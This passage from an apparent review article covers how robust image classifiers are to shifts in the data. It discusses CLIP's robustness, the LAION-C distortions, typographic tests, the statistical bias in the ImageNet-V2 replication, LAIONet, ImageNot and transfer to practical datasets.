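To test the effect of text on robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 labelled ImageNet training images to use as captions. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on the shifted test sets, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

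Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness, and removed most of the text. They started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class.

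| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Each model's accuracy on the shifted sets was about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy, so the full captions added little robustness. For the best model trained on ImageNet images with captions, the share was only 32% to 37%, depending on whether ImageNet-A is included. This comparison is rough because the architectures differ. Both image collections came from Flickr, so the website can't explain the difference, but the way ImageNet's makers selected images might.

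The other two candidates, the class descriptions and the training objective, had little effect. In more than a hundred experiments with different class descriptions, any gain in effective robustness came with a loss of accuracy, and mixing in random guesses produced the same pattern. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse, and that text helps mainly by making such a collection easy to assemble. Their experiments provide good evidence that the source of the images matters, though the models they tested were much less accurate than OpenAI's. The experiments don't show which property of the source matters. YFCC-15M may help because its images are more varied, or because more of them resemble the test images. The conclusion is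 also less secure for ImageNet-A, which they left out of some comparisons because of the bend in its scores.

### How familiar the test images are

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the LAION web collection for images with the kinds of corruption used in ImageNet-C, such as noise and blur, and found them easily. A network trained on ImageNet may never have been trained on a foggy or heavily compressed photograph, but a web-trained one probably has. They also cite research showing that test sets defined by a visual style overlap with LAION-400M. The overlap matters for Fang and colleagues' results because two of their test sets consist of sketches and artistic renditions.

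A training set can contain pictures similar to the test images without containing the test images themselves. Training data may plausibly include copies of ImageNet-A's photographs, because they came from public websites. Copies are a less likely explanation for CLIP's lead on ObjectNet, whose makers commissioned new photographs and marked them with a red border.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

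The 2024 dataset CounterAnimal tests whether CLIP models rely on backgrounds. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 animals that are also ImageNet classes. Its makers removed poor or ambiguous photographs by hand. One part shows the animals in their typical habitats, and the other shows them on uncommon backgrounds, such as grass for polar bears.

The two parts show different animals, which may also differ in size, pose or lighting. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the related objection that neither high accuracy nor a drop in accuracy is enough to show whether a model relies on the animal or the background. The paper therefore introduces COVAR, a set of controlled image variants, and tests 18 CLIP models on it.

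It also criticises CounterAnimal for using accuracy to divide the photographs. If a CLIP model's accuracy determines which backgrounds count as hard, CounterAnimal has the same bias as a test set selected for a model's failures, and a smaller accuracy gap for ImageNet-trained networks would be weak evidence that they rely less on backgrounds.

The pasted birds of Waterbirds give more direct evidence. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for an OpenAI CLIP model:

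| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The wrong background lowers accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. If the class descriptions used the words "waterbird" and "landbird", they may have contributed to these drops, since the words contain "water" and "land".

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that they expected to be rare even in web collections:

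- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar colour.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- *Geometric shapes* covers the picture with shapes such as circles and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with small patches of other pictures.

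One test set contains 131,040 images, made by applying six distortions at five strengths each to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". The highest strength was set so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance, so the average score partly reflects the choice of strengths.

Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%.

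| | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
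| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

EVA-G and EVA02-L, two large vision transformers, score higher on average than the best person, even though the comparison favours people. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is not the same individual across all of them.

The transformers' lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, EVA02-L averages 63.3% and the best person 64.0%. Shapes and stickers cover 62% to 93% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that models do well on them by using the background that remains visible, which would explain part of the models' higher score. People and models also tended to fail on different images.

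To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified, the researchers trained a large CLIP-based network on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Most of the pictures can therefore be classified, though the network may use cues that people don't. The paper gives conflicting figures for this network on shapes and stickers before the extra training, so the size of those gains is unclear.

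Li, Klein and colleagues infer that LAION-C is unfamiliar to web-trained models partly from the models' low scores on it. The scores are weak evidence, since the team deliberately made the distortions strong. Better evidence is that LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, while ImageNet-C is only about 40 from it.

How hard a test set is depends on what the model was trained on. Fog, for example, can be new to an ImageNet-trained network but familiar to CLIP. Visible severity is also a poor guide to difficulty. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about distorted images. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by only 1.6.

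### Misleading text and generated animals

Training on web data also creates weaknesses that older test sets don't target. In a typographic attack, the picture includes the name of the wrong class, such as a label reading "dog" on a cat. A model that has learned to match images with text may then classify the cat as a dog.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on typographic tests, ImageNet-A and generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. The typographic tests include 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached. To generate the animal pictures, they repeatedly altered and recombined prompts, keeping those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. The prompts describe odd but possible scenes, such as dogs wearing clothes on a foggy day.

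CLIP scored 38.25% on the animals, where random guessing would score 10%. The search selected prompts that fooled its target classifier more than 84% of the time, so this score is weak evidence of how often CLIP fails on animal pictures in general. SigLIP 2, a newer family of models that also match images with text, did best on nearly all the test sets. Jia and colleagues suggest that its training data may be more varied, but they didn't test that explanation.

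Versions of CLIP given extra training to resist pixel perturbations scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with attached words, both below standard CLIP's scores. As with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, robustness to pixel perturbations did not carry over to selected photographs.

### Scoring multimodal models as classifiers

GPT-4o and similar models answer in free text, so researchers have to decide which answers to offer and how to match a reply to a class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave GPT-4o the same 625 ImageNet photographs with different lists of options:

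| Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct class and three random classes | 99.6% |
| Correct class and three with similar names | 95.9% |
| Correct class and three that another classifier often confuses with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

Limiting a classifier's options to the right class and three random wrong ones removes nearly all the difficulty. Suppose that, on each image a model gets wrong when choosing from all 1,000 classes, only one wrong class scores higher than the right one. Three classes drawn at random from the other 999 will include that class only 0.3% of the time. An error rate of 25% would then fall to less than 0.1%, although the model would be no better at recognising objects.

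Instead of using multiple choice, researchers can give the model the full list of classes or let it name the object freely. They match a free answer to the class name with the most similar text representation, and can do the same when a model given the full list answers outside it. Kisel and colleagues compared these methods on 31,250 photographs, using ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | Full list | Full list, outside answers converted | Free answer |
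|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

The models' ranking depends on how they are tested. InternVL3.5 beats LLaVA-OneVision by about 21 points when both choose from the full list, but loses by about 3 when both answer freely. LLaVA-OneVision gave an answer outside the list for 27% of the photographs, compared with 1% for InternVL3.5, so much of the 21-point gap reflects how well the models follow instructions.

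Label errors also affect how classifiers compare. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, leads GPT-4o by 13.7 points with the original labels and by 7.7 with corrected ones. The corrected scoring accepts any answer for the 4.3% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 classes, which raises the absolute scores. On photographs where the annotators replaced the original label with a single different one, GPT-4o beats EVA-02 by 38.3% to 26.8%, so EVA-02 has probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling errors.

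How researchers group the photographs can affect accuracy. When they sent GPT-4o ten photographs at a time, its accuracy was 75.8% if the classes were mixed and 86.0% if all ten had the same original label, because it tended to repeat its answer. To compare models like GPT-4o fairly with ordinary classifiers, researchers need to provide the full class list, set a rule for answers outside it, and send the photographs one at a time or in random order.

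## Which results carry over to new images, new classes and real tasks

Classifiers do badly on a hard test set partly because its images come from a new source and partly because someone chose difficult ones. To measure the first effect alone, researchers collect new photographs without selecting those that models misclassify. If accuracy falls on these too, ImageNet scores overstate how well classifiers do on other photographs, even ones not chosen to be difficult.

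### Rebuilding the validation set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed as closely as they could the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr for photographs of each class uploaded in a similar period and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers judged whether each photograph showed the intended class, and the share who selected it is called the photograph's selection frequency. The grids also included photographs from the original validation set so that the researchers could compare the two sets.

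They made three test sets from the same pool of candidates, each with ten photographs per class, and removed wrong labels by hand. The main version, usually called ImageNet-V2, matches the original photographs' selection frequencies class by class. For the second, they drew photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and for the third they took the ten most often selected in each class. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 71%.

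| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Ten most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

On the matched version, models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. With 10,000 photographs, the margin of error is at most one point, so chance doesn't explain the drop. The three versions share a source and a labelling procedure, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them, about as much as it varies among nearly all the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

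The models' ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet stayed 64th. At the top, PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first.

An obvious suspect for the drop is overuse of the validation set, on which researchers had been choosing designs for years. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. But accuracy on the new photographs followed a line with a slope above 1:

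$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

A model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet loses 13.6 points by this formula, and one with 80% loses 11.4. Recht and colleagues conclude that overuse is unlikely to explain the drop, though they concede that it could have added equally to every model's drop without affecting the slope. They suspect that the new photographs are slightly harder, despite the matching.

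### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain why the matching would produce harder photographs. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged ones that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and look rigged, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

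Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, clear ones that 90% of workers would select and doubtful ones that 60% would. In ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered it, 80% are clear. In the new pool from Flickr, 30% are. Now take photographs that eight of ten workers selected. A clear photograph gets that result with probability 0.194 and a doubtful one with probability 0.121, so the share of clear photographs among them is

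$$\frac{0.8\times 0.194}{0.8\times 0.194+0.2\times 0.121}\approx 86\%$$

for ImageNet and

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.194}{0.3\times 0.194+0.7\times 0.121}\approx 41\%$$

for the pool. The measured frequency is identical, but most of the matching photographs from the pool are doubtful ones that got lucky.

If the researchers match the whole range of scores this way, 61% of the new photographs will be clear, compared with 80% of ImageNet's. A classifier that is right on 85% of clear photographs and 55% of doubtful ones then scores 79% on ImageNet and 73% on the new set, a drop of 6 points even though the two sets have the same measured frequencies.

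To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new photographs were actually selected less often, despite their earlier two-point advantage. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team accepted only workers with a good record. The bias also appears in Recht and colleagues' data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the workers' answers per photograph, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

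They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNet-V2 would be if its photographs had the same true selection frequencies $s$ as the original ones:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \int P(\text{right}\mid s)\; p_{\text{orig}}(s)\, ds.$$

Treating the 40-worker frequencies as exact reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but forty workers still leave some noise. A standard correction, which estimates the bias from how the result changes when a worker's answer is left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, the flawed matching accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

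The remaining drop may be even smaller. Some workers are stricter than others, which adds noise that the statistical model leaves out. The original photographs also had to satisfy two groups of workers, years apart, while the new ones had to satisfy only one. However, the correction weakens part of the evidence against overuse of the validation set as an explanation for the drop. The corrected slope of the line is 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that newer models lose less accuracy than older ones.

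ImageNet-V2 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail on new photographs of equal difficulty, and much better evidence that accuracy depends on details of image collection that few benchmark users would think to ask about.

### ImageNet's preference for typical pictures

People checking whether a photograph belongs in a class tend to accept typical ones. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) tested how much this affected ImageNet by rebuilding it without anyone looking at the pictures. They searched the LAION-400M web collection for captions that contained the name of an ImageNet class or a synonym. The caption also had to resemble the dictionary definition of the class, since "puma" on the web usually means the clothing brand rather than the cougar. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

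Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Weighting each class by its frequency in the collection lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the first drop to variety. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images differ more from one another than ImageNet's do, and the networks did worst where the difference was largest. A caption reveals little about a picture beyond what it shows, so choosing images by caption should leave their variety nearly intact. If $x$ is an image, $y$ its class and $S=1$ means that the image made it into the dataset, then roughly

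$$p(x\mid S=1,\,y)\approx p(x\mid y).$$

This fails when the choice depends on the picture itself. If half of all cougar photographs are typical, and annotators accept 90% of the typical ones and 45% of the rest, two thirds of the accepted photographs will be typical.

Three further checks support this account. The ImageNet-V2 version with the lowest selection frequency is most like LAIONet, and the version with the highest is most like ImageNet. The Flickr captions that Fang, Ilharco and colleagues recovered for ImageNet often fit other classes better than the assigned one, so the text alone can't explain why those images were included in ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt also searched LAION for captions close to these, and the images they found were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

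Nobody checked LAIONet's labels image by image, so wrong labels could account for some of the drop in accuracy. Shirali and Hardt respond that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differs by only 2 points between ImageNet and LAIONet. But they acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet, because they used its text network to choose the captions. LAION's makers had also used CLIP to discard images that didn't fit their text. When Shirali and Hardt chose the captions with a different text model, the networks trained on ImageNet still lost 10 to 15 points.

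ImageNet and ImageNet-A are filtered in opposite directions. ImageNet's human annotators favoured pictures that are easy to recognise, while ImageNet-A excludes pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. A classifier's score on either set therefore does not estimate its accuracy on an average photograph of the same classes.

### Why models keep their order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall so much while the ranking survives. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the probability of a right answer is $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

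$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Two test sets with different means and variances then give accuracies that lie on a straight line, once one converts them to the scale of $\Phi^{-1}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{orig}})+v.$$

In the simplest case, the test set has the same variance and a higher average difficulty, so $u=1$ and $v$ is negative. With $v=-0.33$, the predictions are within about a point of the real results for five very different models, including one that predates neural networks on this benchmark.

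| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-V2, with $u=1$ and $v=-0.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 24% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 63% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73% |

So a single number for the test set is nearly enough to convert one score into the other. Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and not a proven explanation. It doesn't identify what makes an image difficult.

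*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) cites a study by Miller and colleagues in which models that were more accurate on familiar data were often more accurate on shifted data too.

### Effective robustness

Models that score higher on the ordinary test set usually score higher on shifted test sets too, so a higher shifted score doesn't show that a model is especially robust to the shift. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher shifted accuracy, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

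They therefore fit a trend line $\beta$ to models with ordinary training. For a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy one would expect on the shifted set. Effective robustness is what the model $f$ achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

The fit uses a transformed scale, but the straight line given above for ImageNet-V2 is close enough for an example. It predicts about 63% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2 therefore has an effective robustness of about 6 points.

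By this measure, most techniques for making networks robust had given no benefit on natural photographs by 2020. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, but even they gained little on separately collected test sets such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The largest gain Taori and colleagues mention on these sets is 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes. More data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

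A positive value can also mislead. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on single video frames with accuracy on the worst frame nearby. On one of the two video sets, networks trained to resist pixel perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But training a ResNet-50 this way lowered its accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. These networks lost less between the two tests mostly because they had less to lose. Taori and colleagues recommend reporting this second comparison as well, which they call relative robustness:

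$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f),$$

where $f'$ is the model with the robustness technique and $f$ the same model without it. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had much more training data, combined high accuracy with an effective robustness of 2.4 points on the same video set and 7.4 on the other.

Effective robustness is harder to interpret on ImageNet-A, where scores bend sharply at the filter model's accuracy and no single trend line fits.

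### A steady trend can leave a shortcut untested

If every improvement on ImageNet brings an improvement on some new test set, it is tempting to conclude that the improvements are real. But the new set may simply contain the same shortcut. Consider a family of classifiers for the cows and camels of the earlier example. Each follows the background on a share $w$ of the images and goes by the animal's shape on the rest, where it is right 90% of the time. If a share $p$ of the animals stand on their usual background, accuracy is

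$$A = 0.9 + (p-0.9)\,w.$$

| Share of images where the classifier follows the background | Ordinary set ($p=95\%$) | New set ($p=97\%$) | Reversed set ($p=5\%$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half | 92.5% | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| All | 95% | 97% | 5% |

Accuracy on the new set rises perfectly in line with accuracy on the ordinary set, by 1.4 points for each extra point. These gains all come from the shortcut, and each extra point on the ordinary set lowers accuracy on the reversed set by 17 points. A researcher who tested only on the new set would therefore pick the classifier that does worst on animals in unusual places.

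A rising trend does not prove that the shortcut still works, because real classifiers also differ in how well they recognise shapes. In ObjectNet, people photographed objects in randomly assigned rooms, and accuracy there still follows ImageNet accuracy closely. If all the models depend on backgrounds to a similar degree, they lose similar amounts of accuracy and keep their order. A tight trend does show that, among models with equal ordinary accuracy, the test barely distinguishes those that depend on a shortcut from those that don't. Finding out whether a model depends on a shortcut requires comparing its accuracy on matching and mismatched images, as in the tests with swapped backgrounds.

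### New classes and new training data

Most studies of whether ImageNet results hold elsewhere reuse much of ImageNet. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) lists five overlaps: altered copies of the same images, the same source (Flickr), the same classes, the same use of human annotators, and networks already trained on ImageNet. Any of these could explain why model rankings stay stable. Such studies therefore cannot show whether the network designs that did best on ImageNet are better in general or only suit ImageNet. Testing that would require training the designs on a different dataset.

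Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different from it as possible. It has 1,000 classes, including "cleats" and "batter", with 1,000 images each. To build it, the researchers took nouns from WordNet, removed those that ImageNet uses, and searched LAION-5B for images with matching captions. They measured the match with RoBERTa, which processes only text, so it couldn't depend on whether a picture looked like ImageNet's. No one checked the labels by hand. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

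They then trained nine designs from scratch, from AlexNet to EfficientNet V2, starting from each design's ImageNet settings. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they might have kept tuning a model until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs in advance and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train at all.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet scored about 40%, compared with 57% on ImageNet, and EfficientNet V2, the best design, scored about 60%, compared with 85%. EfficientNet V2 was therefore about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When the accuracies of all nine designs are expressed relative to AlexNet's, the scores on the two datasets have a correlation of 0.99.

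This is strong evidence that a decade of progress on ImageNet was not specific to ImageNet. It is weaker evidence for choosing between two recent designs, because the nine designs are milestones spread over ten years, and large gaps are easy to reproduce. The training recipes also differed between designs. EfficientNet V2 was trained for up to 600 passes through the data, with training images mixed together, while AlexNet was trained for up to 90 passes without mixing, so some of the ranking may be due to the recipes.

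Salaudeen and Hardt also infer that a benchmark may not need clean labels to rank models. That seems right when label errors affect all models equally. It is a riskier assumption for a test set filtered to keep images that models misclassify, because the filter concentrates wrong labels among the few images that determine the score.

ImageNot does not test whether networks rely on shortcuts such as backgrounds, because each network was tested on images from the same collection it was trained on. Any shortcut in the training images would also have worked in the test. The result is about methods of building and training classifiers, and a method can improve on earlier ones even if its networks still rely on backgrounds.

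### Camera traps, skin lesions and satellites

ImageNot still consists of web pictures, whereas Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. They further trained 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%, on each dataset and tuned the settings extensively. The table covers the networks above 70% on ImageNet. Each dataset has its own measure of success, which they put on a scale from 0 to 100.

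| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, better ImageNet networks brought almost no benefit. For the satellite images, this may be because the task is already solved, since most of the networks exceed 99%. The eye scans still left room for improvement. They came from a public competition whose winners scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors where 1 is perfect. The best single networks that Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt submitted scored 0.896, and only after they had added training data, used larger images and altered the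 images in more varied ways. These changes raised the score by at least 0.03, an improvement that newer architectures had not provided.

How well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on a real task also depends on the measure used. For melanoma, it predicts plain accuracy better than it predicts the competition's measure, which accounts for how rare the disease is in the data.

These findings conflict with ImageNot less than they seem to. When Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt included the weakest networks, all six tasks showed an upward trend, and ImageNot's ranking also starts with AlexNet. The early gains in accuracy seem to have carried over more widely than the later ones. The source of the images probably matters too. With the same set-up, they found a strong correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, which is made up of web pictures, and a standard measure of distance places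 the six practical datasets further from ImageNet than the usual web benchmarks. Still, each correlation in the table is based on fewer than 19 networks, most of them close together in accuracy, so a moderate correlation could easily be missed.

The six practical datasets share something that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. For five of them, a network's average score on the others helped predict its score even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. The exception was the satellite image dataset, where little variation in scores was left to predict.

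The same kind of analysis could show whether hard test sets are useful in practice. This would mean replacing the average over other tasks with a network's score on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet and checking whether the prediction improves. The results being predicted would also have to reflect the changes that happen in use. The camera-trap results above come only from locations that also appear in the training pictures. Networks may rank differently at new locations, where Beery and colleagues found more than twice the error they found at familiar ones.

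### Accuracies and rankings

Freiesleben and Zezulka (discussed in the first section) advise caution about treating ImageNet error rates as error rates for image classification in general, mainly because accuracy is so sensitive to where the images come from. They consider ImageNet's rankings of models much better supported, since models that do well on it also tend to do well on other benchmarks. They think this is enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress.

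The evidence cited for stable rankings comes mostly from collections of web pictures, such as CIFAR-10, ImageNet-V2, LAIONet and ImageNot. Rankings do seem stable on those collections. Results on the six practical datasets suggest that rankings are less stable outside the web, at least among networks that are already good. Rankings also don't hold on test sets shaped by one model's errors, where a ResNet-50 and a CLIP model with equal ImageNet accuracy can each beat the other by a wide margin, depending on the test set.

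The gaps between models may change in size even when the ranking stays the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the differences between models on ImageNet shrank when annotators could give an image several labels. A two-point lead on the original labels is therefore better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how much more accurate it is.
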